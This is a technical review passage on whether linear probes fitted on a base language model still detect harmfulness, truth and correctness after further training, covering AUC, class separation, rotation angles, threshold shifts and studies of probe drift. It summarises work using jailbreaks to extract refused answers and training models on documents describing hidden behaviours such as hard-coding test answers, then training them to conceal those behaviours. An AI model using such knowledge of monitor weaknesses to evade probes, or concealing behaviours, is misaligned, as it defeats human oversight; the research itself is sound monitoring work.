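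Control labels can also show how far distillation normally turns a direction. Tsatsos built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, crediting the idea to the control tasks that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. Thirty-five come from the possible ways of dividing the eight prompt groups into two sets of four, and the other three from whether a prompt begins with "How", contains a capitalised word after the first, or is longer than the median. Tsatsos found that distillation turned these directions roughly as far as the one for harmful requests, so a large angle for harmfulness is not unusual.

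### Question tokens or the chain of thought

A probe on a reasoning model can read activations from the question or from the chain of thought that follows, and the results can differ a lot.

Zhang and colleagues trained probes to pick out the correct answer from the activations of seven related Qwen2.5-7B models, which included base, instruction-tuned, distilled and reinforcement-learning versions. They fitted a new probe to each model, so the study did not test whether a frozen probe transfers from one model to another. When the probes read only the question, further training of the models usually improved probe accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and by 12 at most, while the accuracy of the models' written answers rose by as much as 54 points.

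On three hard true-or-false tasks, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the probe's confidence in the correct answer predicted whether the model would answer correctly. For the instruction-tuned model and DeepSeek's distilled model, the AUC was 0.51 to 0.59 when the probe read the question and 0.62 to 0.90 when it read the end of the reasoning. The probe's confidence before and after the reasoning correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.30). On logic problems where probes were already nearly perfect at the question, however, their accuracy tended to fall as the chain of thought went on, most of all in the strong reasoning models.

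Task difficulty also matters. Boppana and colleagues used probes to predict the answer the model would eventually give, whether right or wrong. On MMLU-Redux, which has mostly factual multiple-choice questions, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% from the first reasoning step to the last in 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, accuracy started much lower and climbed gradually. A probe applied at the start of the reasoning may therefore be good enough for easy questions but nearly useless for hard ones.

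Reading the middle of a chain of thought also requires a different kind of probe. A linear probe classifies a single token's activation. Boppana and colleagues compared it with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, combines the activations using those weights, and classifies the result. On DeepSeek-R1 and MMLU-Redux, with accuracy averaged over all positions in the response, the attention probe reached 88.0% and the linear probe 31.9%, barely above chance. The linear probe probably does poorly because the model does not keep its current answer in every token's activation, so a probe that takes one arbitrary token usually misses it.

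The result does not rule out single-token probes. The linear probe improved slightly towards the end of the response, and Zhang and colleagues got good results from a single position by adding special tokens after the reasoning and reading the last one. Those tokens can gather information from the whole text through the model's attention. But if a frozen linear probe fails on tokens scattered through a chain of thought, that is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning training unless a linear probe trained on the successor succeeds at the same positions.

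### Why both models must read the same text

An activation depends on the model and on the text it is processing. If the base model reads its own answers and the successor reads its own, a change in the probe's score mixes the two. Write s(M, T) for the average score when model M reads text T. The total change from the base model to the successor splits into

[s(successor, successor's text) − s(base, successor's text)] + [s(base, successor's text) − s(base, base's text)].

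The first bracket measures how training changed the model's processing of the same text, and the second measures the effect of the new text with the model held fixed.

In a student project for a Stanford reinforcement-learning course, almost all of the shift along a probe direction came from changes in the text of the model's responses. The student used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already a chat model, on questions where the user states a wrong answer. The reward counted correct answers and subtracted points when a second model judged the response too deferential. The student then measured the responses along a difference-of-means direction for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user against the truth. The second model's deference score fell after training, as intended, but the average position along the direction rose by 0.29. When the original model read the trained model's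 responses, the rise was 0.32. The difference of −0.03 is the part due to the change in the model itself, and the student attributed it to noise.

In another run, the student added the sycophancy direction to the penalty, and the score fell by 2.76. The original model reproduced 2.01 of that drop when it read the same text, so the remaining 27% or so came from changed weights. Training can therefore alter how a model processes text when the reward targets the probe directly. The project covers one model, one trait and 200 test prompts, and the 0.29 rise is about an eighth of the normal spread between responses.

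Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by swapping chains of thought between models. When the instruction-tuned model read reasoning written by the base model or the distilled model, its probe accuracy was closer to the writing model's than to its own accuracy on reasoning it had written itself. Rows of dots, repeated questions and reasoning about an unrelated problem produced no comparable gain, so extra computation alone was not the cause.

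Tsatsos feeds every model the raw text with no chat template (the fixed markers that chat software wraps around a user's message) and no start token, so a base model and its successors process identical tokens. But the chat models then run outside the format their developers trained them on, and a probe that works on raw text may do worse in deployment. A second run in the chat format can measure any difference, provided the base model gets the same markers.

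For reasoning, the experimenter can save chains of thought and run both models over them. If the chains all come from the successor, the base model processes text it would rarely write, although Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning from the full DeepSeek-R1 improved probe accuracy even in a base model. If they all come from the base model, the test leaves out the long reasoning that a monitor would process in use. Running both sets takes little extra work and shows whether the result depends on which model wrote the text.

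## Measuring the accuracy kept and the direction moved

Once a probe has passed its checks on the base model, the experimenter takes three measurements at the same layer and on the same held-out texts. The first is the AUC on the successor of the frozen probe, which keeps the weights, offset and standardisation values fitted on the base model. The second is the AUC of a new probe fitted on the successor with the same training texts and settings. The third is the angle between the two models' difference-of-means directions for the concept.

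Duan subtracts the frozen probe's AUC on the base model from its AUC on the successor, leaving out probes that scored below 0.75 on the base model because they had little accuracy to lose. Someone running the monitor would notice this difference, but it can be zero even when a refitted probe would do better. For example, the frozen probe might score 0.90 on both models while the successor's own probe scores 0.93. This case is realistic, because in all eight of Tsatsos's pairs the successor's own probe scored higher than the base model's probe had on the base model.

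### Turning AUC into class separation

AUC is awkward for these comparisons because it is compressed near 1. Raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 takes about as much extra separation between the classes as raising it from 0.80 to 0.87. The class separation d', a measure from signal detection theory, doesn't have this problem. It is the distance between the two classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within a class.

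To connect the two, suppose the scores of each class follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) with the same spread σ, and the averages are d'σ apart. Pick one positive and one negative example at random and subtract the negative score from the positive one. The difference is also Gaussian. Its average is d'σ, and its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its spread is σ√2. AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero, which gives

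AUC = Φ(d'/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Running the formula backwards gives d' = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC). An AUC of 0.93, for example, corresponds to d' = 1.414 × 1.476 = 2.09.

Tsatsos uses this conversion to define the share kept, which is the frozen probe's d' on the successor divided by the d' of the successor's own probe. A share of 1 means refitting would gain nothing. The share can exceed 1 because the successor's own probe learns from a limited number of examples and may not be the best possible. In Du and colleagues' test on statements about cities, the base model's probe slightly outscored the instruct model's own. The share is undefined if the successor's own probe ranks every pair correctly, since Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. XSTest's prompts form 50,000 unsafe-safe pairs, so an AUC of 0.9999 would mean only five pairs were in the wrong order.

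### What a turned direction costs

Suppose the successor's two classes are round Gaussian clouds with standard deviation σ in every direction, and their centres are a distance D apart. The best probe points from one centre to the other and has d' = D/σ. Along a probe at an angle θ to that line, the centres are only D cos θ apart but the spread is still σ, so the probe's d' is (D/σ) cos θ. The share of the best d' that it keeps is therefore exactly cos θ.

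For a successor whose own probe has an AUC of 0.93, a turn of 35 degrees reduces d' from 2.09 to 1.71 and the AUC to 0.887. How much a given turn matters depends heavily on how well the classes were separated to begin with:

| Angle | Share of d' kept | Frozen AUC if own probe scores 0.93 | Frozen AUC if own probe scores 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.930 | 0.9999 |
| 35° | 0.82 | 0.887 | 0.999 |
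| 60° | 0.50 | 0.770 | 0.969 |
| 63° | 0.45 | 0.747 | 0.953 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In the right-hand column, a probe that has lost more than half of its separation still has an AUC of about 0.95. A high frozen AUC on an easy dataset is therefore weak evidence that the direction did not move. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) measured much larger separations, roughly 8 to 40, when every text contained an explicit demographic marker, as in "He is a doctor" against "She is a doctor". At a separation of 8, a probe with a cosine of 0.45 would still have an AUC above 0.99.

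A small loss of AUC can also mean many more missed positives for a monitor that has to keep false alarms rare. With Gaussian scores, a threshold that flags 1% of negatives lies 2.33 standard deviations above the negative average and catches a share Φ(d' − 2.33) of the positives. That share is 41% at d' = 2.09 and 27% at d' = 1.71. The 35-degree turn thus lowers the AUC by about 4 points and the number of harmful requests caught by a third. Duan found a similar gap in updated chat models, where harmfulness probes lost a median of 0.024 in AUC but 0.10 in the share of positives caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

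### When the cosine misleads

Real activations are not round clouds. They vary much more in some directions than in others, and coordinates vary together. Let δ be the successor's average positive activation minus its average negative one, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies within a class and how much each pair of coordinates varies together. For a probe with weights w, the two average scores are w·δ apart and the scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw, so

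d'(w) = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw).

This formula predates language-model probing. Hassan, Huttunen and colleagues used it in *Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Metric for Linear Classifiers* (2019) to estimate a classifier's AUC from its training data alone. Hai and Li give the weights that maximise the formula's AUC, w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ, and prove that no classifier, linear or not, can reach a higher one when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance.

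The same expression can be written as |δ| cos θ / σ_w, where θ is the angle between w and δ, and σ_w is the spread of activations along w. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive this formula for a change of context within one network, where a probe trained to tell squares from circles on red shapes is tested on blue ones. In their small simulated network, the formula tracked the probe's actual error closely. If |δ| and σ_w stay fixed, the error depends only on the cosine. Further training of a language model can change both, and then the cosine alone may overestimate or underestimate the error.

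The cosine between the class-average differences in the two models can underestimate how well a frozen probe transfers. Suppose that in both models, activations within each class have a standard deviation of 1 along the first coordinate and 3 along the second, and the coordinates vary independently. In the base model, the class averages differ by (2, 0), so the best probe reads only the first coordinate and has d' = 2. In the successor, they differ by (2, 2), a turn of 45 degrees. The cosine is 0.71, which would suggest that the frozen probe keeps 71% of the available separation. But the second coordinate is so noisy that the new difference there helps any probe very little. The best possible d' in the successor is √(4 + 4/9) = 2.11, and the frozen probe still gets 2, or 95% of it.

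The angle can also overstate how well a probe transfers. Suppose the class difference is (2, 0) in both models, so the angle is zero, and the base model has independent noise with variance 1 in each coordinate. The frozen probe reads only the first coordinate and has a d' of 2 and an AUC of 0.92. Further training then adds an unrelated feature with variance 3 that shifts both coordinates equally, so the covariance matrix has rows (4, 3) and (3, 4). The frozen probe's d' drops to 2/√4 = 1 and its AUC to 0.76. A new probe with weights (4, −3) uses the second coordinate to cancel part of the unrelated feature, and reaches a d' of 1.51 and an AUC of 0.86. The frozen probe's d' is a third lower than the new probe's, even though the concept's direction did not change.

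A cosine that includes the covariance gives the right answer in this example. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) defines it for two probes w_A and w_B as

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)).

For the frozen weights (1, 0) and the new weights (4, −3), the ordinary cosine is 0.80. The cosine weighted by the within-class covariance is 0.66, which equals the share of the separation kept. The two are equal whenever w_B is the best possible probe, because Σw_B then points along δ and the weighted cosine reduces to the ratio of the two separations.

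*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested truthfulness probes across domains, with Σ computed from all the test data. The covariance-weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well the probes transferred (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine explained 56%, and in some conditions only 1%. The activations had 8,192 coordinates, but most of their variation lay in fewer than 100 directions, so the ordinary cosine gave weight to thousands of directions that could hardly affect a score.

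In a transfer study, the weighted cosine is more useful for explaining the frozen probe's accuracy on the successor than for replacing the accuracy measurement. Computing it requires fitting a new probe on the successor, and the labelled examples needed for that could be used to score the frozen probe directly.

Tsatsos's frozen probes kept somewhat more separation on the distilled models than cos θ predicts. One possible reason is that the direction turned into noisy directions, as in the 45-degree example. Another is that Tsatsos measured the angle between difference-of-means directions, while the frozen probe is a logistic regression whose weights already differed from the base model's difference of means.

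### A shift that AUC does not detect

Further training may move every activation by about the same vector a, whatever the class. This adds about w·a to every score. AUC and the rotation angle don't change, because δ and Σ stay the same, but a fixed threshold can misclassify examples.

Suppose a probe has d' = 2 and its scores are measured in units of the within-class spread. Negatives average −1, positives average +1, and the threshold is at the midpoint, 0. The probe catches 84% of positives and wrongly flags 16% of negatives, so its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) is 0.84. No other threshold can do better, since *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) gives the lowest possible balanced error for two such classes as Φ(−d'/2), which is 0.16 here, with a matching AUC of 0.92.

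If every activation shifts so that all scores go up by 2, negatives average +1 and positives +3. The AUC is still 0.92. The probe now catches 99.9% of positives, but it also flags 84% of negatives, and its balanced accuracy is 0.58. A shift of 2 in the other direction would give the same balanced accuracy, but the probe would miss 84% of positives and flag 0.1% of negatives.

Tsatsos's frozen probes showed a somewhat similar pattern on OR-Bench, a separate test set that includes harmless requests that sound harmful. At a threshold of zero, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Their AUC for separating these requests from toxic ones changed by at most 0.042.

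A study should therefore report balanced accuracy at the base model's threshold next to the AUC. Formulas for transfer error can omit this failure. Yang and colleagues, for example, re-centre the blue shapes on their own midpoint before applying the red probe, which in effect assumes that someone has already reset the threshold. Moving a threshold takes much less work than refitting a probe, and realignment can often correct the shift without labels.

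### Putting both models in one coordinate system

An angle depends on the coordinates used to measure it, which Lee and Kondor (2026) formalize in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. Suppose we replace every activation h with Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and adjust the rest of the network to compensate. A probe with weights w becomes a probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw and gives every input the same score as before, so the AUC is unchanged. But the angle between the old and new weights could be almost anything. Lee and Kondor also prove that if two models produce identical output scores through a final linear layer, then, under mild conditions, their last-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map, plus a constant shift if the layer has offsets.

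An angle between probe directions from separately trained models means little unless the models' coordinates are aligned first. A reasoning-trained model at least starts from its base model's coordinates, but the angle still depends heavily on how we choose to scale each coordinate.

Suppose activations have a spread of 100 along one coordinate and 1 along another. The base model's class difference is (100, 1), and the successor's is (100, −1). The raw cosine is 0.9998, so the direction seems unchanged. Dividing each coordinate by its spread gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. The successor separates the classes in the opposite order on the second coordinate, but this barely changes the raw cosine because the first coordinate is a hundred times larger.

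Language models have coordinates like this. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* distinguishes two kinds of extreme value. A massive activation is a huge number that appears at very few tokens, while an outlier feature is a coordinate that is large at most tokens. None of the outlier features in LLaMA2-7B (10) or LLaMA2-13B (25) shared a coordinate with a massive activation. An outlier feature will affect a probe at whichever token the probe reads, while a massive activation affects it only at the few tokens where the activation occurs.

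The size of the problem varies by model. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B are around 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B grow gradually over the layers and reach only 30 to 40. In models with very large activations in the middle layers, one or two directions can account for 50% to 90% of the variation in those layers, where many experimenters place their probes.

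Cosines are known to be sensitive to such coordinates. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) attributes this finding to earlier work on word embeddings and examines it in models that represent words in context. In Tsatsos's data for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the raw cosine between the base model's direction and the distilled model's ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending only on which group of prompts was held out. When the coordinates were rescaled, the cosine averaged 0.820, with an interval of ±0.007.

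The rescaling divides both models' activations by the base model's standard deviation in each coordinate. Using each model's own standard deviations would put the two directions in slightly different units, though Tsatsos found that this changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the layers used for the probes. Another remedy is to set extreme coordinates to zero. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) does this for Gemma models, where one extreme coordinate made the directions for negation in different languages seem much more alike than they were. Zeroing is simple if there is one such coordinate, but it requires a rule for which coordinates count as extreme, and it discards their contribution.

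Rescaling also corrects the angle in the 45-degree example. Dividing by spreads of 1 and 3 makes the successor's class difference (2, 0.67), only 18 degrees from the base model's. The cosine of 18° is about 0.95, which matches the 95% that the frozen probe kept. Rescaling doesn't help in the example with the unrelated feature, because two coordinates are correlated there, and dividing each by its own spread doesn't remove the correlation.

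### Why probe weights can differ when the concept has not moved

The difference of means is a better measure of how far the concept's direction moved than a comparison of the frozen probe's weights with those of the successor's own probe, because the weights depend on the noise as well as on the concept, as Marks and Tegmark argue. In the unrelated-feature example, the best weights turn by 37 degrees, from (1, 0) to (4, −3), even though the class difference is (2, 0) in both models.

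Neuroscientists have the same problem when they decode brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes decoders that give weight to locations with no relevant signal because this cancels noise from elsewhere. The study corrects for this with the Haufe transformation, which multiplies the weights by the covariance of the data. In the example, multiplying (4, −3) by the covariance matrix gives (7, 0), which points in the original direction.

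One model can thus have two good directions for one concept, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses both. It uses the plain difference of means to trace how a model builds up a concept. To measure classification accuracy, it reduces the activations from 2,304 coordinates to 200 and then uses a version corrected for covariance.

Regularisation and limited data also make probe weights differ. Tsatsos found that the cosine similarity between the base and distilled models' probe weights (0.67 to 0.77) was lower than that between the two models' difference-of-means directions. The study did not measure how much two probes on the same model would differ, so Tsatsos treats the weight cosines only as lower bounds on agreement.

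Probes trained on different examples can point in very different directions even when the model is the same. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports results for ten logistic-regression probes for toxic comments, all on the same model and each trained on its own 500 examples from one dataset. The average cosine between their weights was 0.25, or about 76 degrees. An angle of 76 degrees between a base model's probe and a successor's probe trained on different examples would therefore not be evidence that the successor had changed.

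### How large an angle has to be

A difference-of-means direction also has sampling error. Suppose the two classes are round clouds in k dimensions with separation d', and the direction is estimated twice, each time from a separate sample of n examples per class. The expected cosine between the two estimates is roughly d'²/(d'² + 2k/n). With d' = 2 and n = 100, this is 0.67 (48 degrees) for k = 100 and only 0.05 for k = 4,096. The second figure is too low for real activations, which vary mostly in a limited number of directions, but a few hundred prompts can easily leave tens of degrees of uncertainty.

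The experimenter can measure this noise floor by splitting the prompts in half at random, computing the direction from each half on the same model, taking the cosine between the two directions, and repeating for many splits. The corrected cosine is the cosine between the base model's direction from one half and the successor's direction from the other, divided by the square root of the product of the two same-model cosines. If the cosine is 0.90 within each model and 0.72 across models, the corrected cosine is 0.80.

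When both models read the same prompts, the two directions share some of their sampling error, so the plain cosine is less noisy than the split halves suggest. Tsatsos's noise-corrected check with 200 splits agreed with the plain cosine to within 0.03 for every direction.

An angle well above the noise floor may not be specific to the concept, since distillation turned Tsatsos's control directions about as far as the direction for harmful requests. Such controls only work if their labels are nearly independent of the concept; otherwise they partly measure the concept itself. In Tsatsos's data, the arbitrary splits had a correlation of at most 0.10 with the safety label. The control for whether a prompt began with "How" had the highest correlation, at 0.23.

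AUC has a noise floor too, which matters most for claims that a concept is lost. Hai and Li use a known formula for a probe at chance, whose AUC has mean 0.5 and variance (n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12 n₊n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative test examples. With 25 of each, as in most of Tsatsos's held-out groups, the standard deviation is 0.08, so an AUC of 0.60 is consistent with chance. With all 450 XSTest prompts, the standard deviation is 0.03.

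The texts can also limit the score. In Hai and Li's model, if only 30% of texts contain evidence about the label, even a perfect reader of that evidence cannot exceed an AUC of about 0.76. They recommend calling a null result from too small a sample "underpowered", not evidence of absence. A low own-probe score on the successor therefore counts as a loss only if a probe did well on the base model with the same texts.

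### Reading the measurements together

In the table below, "close" and "well below" need a cut-off. Duan's cut-off of 0.05 AUC is reasonable in the middle of the scale, but comparing separations is better for scores near 1. Angles are "small" or "large" relative to the same-model noise floor.

| Frozen probe on the successor | Successor's own probe | Rotation angle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the own probe | High | Small | Preserved |
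| Close to the own probe | High | Large | Preserved for this probe, because the turn barely affects its scores. Controls show whether other directions turned as much |
| AUC close to the own probe, but accuracy at the old threshold much lower | High | Any | Preserved direction, moved threshold |
| Well below the own probe | High | Large | Moved |
| Well below the own probe | High | Small | Moved in the sense that the probe needs new weights. The likely cause is a change in the noise around the concept |
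| Well below 0.5 | High | Above 90° | Moved so far that the frozen probe ranks examples in reverse |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5, although a probe did well on the base model | Unreliable | Lost at this layer, if the test set is large enough and other settings for the own probe also fail |
| Well above the own probe | Low | Any | Uninformative until the own probe has better settings or more data |
| Near 1 | Near 1 | Large | Preserved on these texts, but uninformative about harder ones |
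| Low | Low, and the probe was already poor on the base model | Any | Uninformative |
| Same as on the base model | Same as on the base model | Near zero, with almost identical activations in both models | Uninformative about whether probes survive larger changes |

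## Results for truthfulness and answer correctness

Truth probes predict whether a statement in the input is true, while correctness probes predict whether the model's own answer is right. Truth probes have kept working after post-training more reliably than correctness probes, but tests of their transfer from a base model cover only its instruction-tuned versions. Most evidence on reinforcement learning comes from correctness probes.

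### Truth probes on instruction-tuned models

Du and colleagues ran the most direct test. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with its Instruct version and with an SFT-only model trained on the Tülu 3 data, and they compared Mistral-7B-v0.3 with its Instruct version. None of these Instruct or SFT-only models is a reasoning-trained model.

Du and colleagues used six sets of simple true and false statements, each on one topic, such as which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means or which class an animal belongs to. The sets range from 164 statements (animals) to 1,496 (cities). For each topic, they computed a difference-of-means direction from the other five topics, at the last token and at one layer (12 for Llama, 13 for Mistral), and used it to classify that topic's statements. A probe that had only learned vocabulary would do badly on this test, because chemical symbols and Spanish words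 don't appear in statements about cities.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of each model's own probe and of the frozen probe from the base model.

| Test topic | Llama base, own | Llama SFT, own | Llama SFT, frozen | Llama Instruct, own | Llama Instruct, frozen | Mistral Instruct, own | Mistral Instruct, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
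| Spanish words | 97.2 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 | 87.9 | 90.2 |
| Animals | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 76.1 | 76.3 |

The frozen probe beat the successor's own probe in 12 of the 18 comparisons, and its average lead over all 18 was about one point. Its worst result was on animals with Llama Instruct, where it lost 2.3 points, or roughly four statements out of 164. It also kept its accuracy on the scientific facts, where there was plenty of room for a drop, so the result isn't just because the test was too easy to reveal a failure.

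In the cities row, the same base-model probe scored 81.1% on the base model and 95.9% on Llama Instruct, so the Instruct model's activations must separate true from false city statements more cleanly along the probe's direction. Because the table gives accuracy and not AUC, the result is also evidence against a large uniform shift in scores, unless the experimenters re-centred each model's activations first.

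Du and colleagues also planned to include an SFT-only version of Mistral but dropped it because it did no better than guessing on these datasets. The paper doesn't make clear whether the probes or the model's answers failed. If probes fitted on the model itself failed, it may have lost a representation of truth that the base model had, since the base model's probes scored 75% to 99%. In a separate experiment, where the SFT-only model labeled statements TRUE or FALSE after four worked examples, it did well on all but one dataset, and those datasets included cities and Spanish words.

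Du and colleagues also tested whether steering with the base model's truth direction could change a successor's answers. The prompt gave four labelled examples, then a new statement for the model to label TRUE or FALSE. They added the direction to the activations to push the model towards TRUE, or subtracted it to push towards FALSE, and measured the effect as the fraction of the possible change that occurred. For example, let P be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over false statements. If steering raises P from −0.8 to 0.7, the effect is (0.7 + 0.8)/(1 + 0.8), or 0.83, where 1 would be a complete flip.

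On Llama Instruct, the base model's direction had effects of 0.66 to 0.90, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for Llama Instruct's own direction. The base direction trailed by at most 0.03 on any topic. The results for the SFT model and Mistral Instruct were just as close. The base direction's small advantages mean little, because the test adds each vector at its full length and a longer vector has a larger effect. But the base direction would not have worked this well if it had lost its meaning in the later models, and the base model's refusal direction mostly failed a similar test.

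### Whether there is a truth direction to preserve

All six topics in the transfer test use affirmative statements, so a probe could succeed by detecting that "Paris" and "France" go together rather than whether the sentence is true. Negated statements can distinguish these two kinds of probe. "The city of Paris is not in France" contains the same association but is false, so a probe that detects association would rank false negated statements above true ones and get an AUC below 0.5.

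Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, ran this check on four Llama models and their chat versions. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about one topic and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUC above 0.5 as a success:

| Model | Topics passed, base | Topics passed, chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
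| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Capability here isn't the same as size, since Llama-3.1-8B did far better than Llama-2-7B. Their test for consistency is lenient, because a probe with an AUC of 0.55 would pass it but be nearly useless as a monitor. The choice of probe mattered little from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, so the failures seem to come from the models rather than the probes.

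On statements about animals, probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58, while probes on the real model reached 1.0. The probes therefore did not construct the truth signal themselves.

Bao and colleagues fitted each probe on the model they tested, so their results don't directly measure transfer. But instruction tuning changed the number of topics passed in only one of the four families, which is consistent with a mostly preserved representation. The results also limit what can be concluded from the successful transfer on Llama-3.1-8B, because on some topics the direction that survived instruction tuning may encode association more than truth. For a pair of base and reasoning-trained models, the negation test should be run on the base model before any transfer. If the base model fails it, a later change in the probe's accuracy can't show what happened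 to the model's representation of truth.

### Answers that a chat model refuses to give

A chat model may refuse a question that its base model answers freely. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) tested whether a probe from the base model could recover the withheld answer. The study used Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B and Yi-6B with their chat versions, and asked for numbers such as a country's average IQ or an occupation's rate of substance abuse. These questions often have no reliable true answer, so the labels were the model's own answers.

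They gave each base model a harmless sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation, and recorded the last token's activation. They then asked the base model the question and fitted a linear regression to predict its numerical answer from the activation. They applied this regression unchanged to the chat model's activations for the same sentence, and compared the predictions with the numbers the chat model gave when a jailbreak prompt got past its refusals.

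The transferred probes often did about as well as probes fitted on the chat model, most clearly for countries. Probes fitted on Gemma-2-9B's chat version typically reached correlations of about 0.7, and some exceeded 0.9. Transfer was much worse in some cases, especially for political figures and invented personal names. Many of these cases are weak evidence that instruction tuning changed the model's representations, because the chat model's own probe also did badly. A model probably has little to represent about an invented name.

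This test is harder than the one on factual statements because the labels change along with the model. The base model and the jailbroken chat model may give different numbers, and the probe would then fail even if its direction still captured the same information. The jailbreak also matters, since transfer was more reliable for answers obtained with five worked examples than for those obtained with a role-playing prompt. The test is more lenient in one respect, because correlation ignores any uniform shift or rescaling of the predictions. Shrivastava and Holtzman also report the correlation at the best layer, which makes probes look slightly better than they are.

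They then checked whether the decoded numbers were related to the model's other judgements. They asked the chat models to compare pairs, such as which of two countries has more income inequality, and converted the wins and losses into a ranking score for each item. For some attributes of occupations, including the percentage of women, these scores had a correlation above 0.7 with the probe's predictions. The evidence is correlational and also required jailbreaking, but it suggests that instruction tuning suppressed the answers more than the information behind them.

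### A frozen truth probe after training on false documents

*Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a frozen truth probe across many checkpoints. It starts from a post-trained model rather than a base model, and the later training did not teach reasoning. The paper studies synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers write thousands of documents describing an invented reality and train a model on them as if they were ordinary text. These documents described a fictional AI system with one of four hidden behaviours, such as an unusual concern for animal welfare or a habit of hard-coding the answers to programming tests.

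Nutter and colleagues made two versions of each model. For the "native" version, they trained the post-trained model directly on the documents. For the "grafted" version, they trained an adapter on the base model and then added its weight changes to the post-trained model. They then trained some versions to hide the behaviour, using either supervised fine-tuning or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on answers labelled as good or bad.

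The probe was a logistic regression trained on the unmodified post-trained model's activations for 1,600 true and false statements about cities, translations, number comparisons and general facts. With one topic held out at a time, its AUC averaged 0.947 on Qwen3-14B and 0.966 on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with a worst case of 0.615 on Qwen. Two tests applied the frozen probe to every checkpoint. The first used factual statements, both as plain text and in the models' chat format. The second measured whether the probe could separate real things, such as penicillin, from fictional and made-up ones, using statements like "Penicillin exists in the real world." The table shows AUCs averaged over the four behaviours.

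| Checkpoint | Qwen: facts, plain | Qwen: facts, chat format | Qwen: real vs not real | Llama: facts, plain | Llama: facts, chat format | Llama: real vs not real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.844 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.843 |
| Documents, native | 0.980 | 0.899 | 0.649 | 0.964 | 0.939 | 0.819 |
| Documents, grafted | 0.991 | 0.949 | 0.753 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.829 |
| Then KTO, native | 0.981 | 0.913 | 0.751 | 0.971 | 0.944 | 0.804 |
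| Then KTO, grafted | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.831 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.833 |
| Then supervised, native | 0.993 | 0.949 | 0.907 | 0.991 | 0.963 | 0.817 |
| Then supervised, grafted | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.999 | 0.957 | 0.827 |

The probe's performance barely changed on plain factual statements, but this test is lenient because it probably reuses the probe's training statements. The unmodified model's score of 1.000 matches the probe's score on its training data. The drop was larger in chat format. On Qwen, the AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.899 after native training, a loss of more than a third of the class separation if the scores are normally distributed. The lowest AUC among the four behaviours was 0.835, for a habit of praising one company's safety research. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model, the probe scored 1.000 in both versions, but the test covered only one behaviour and only plain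 statements.

The grafted versions usually kept more of the probe's accuracy, although both versions were trained on the same documents. Nutter and colleagues suggest that training directly on the post-trained weights interferes with what the model learned in post-training. For someone maintaining a probe, the order of training steps can therefore matter as much as their content.

The drift table doesn't include probes refitted on the changed checkpoints, so it can't show whether the facts were still linearly readable in Qwen's chat format along some other direction.

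### Correctness probes during reinforcement learning

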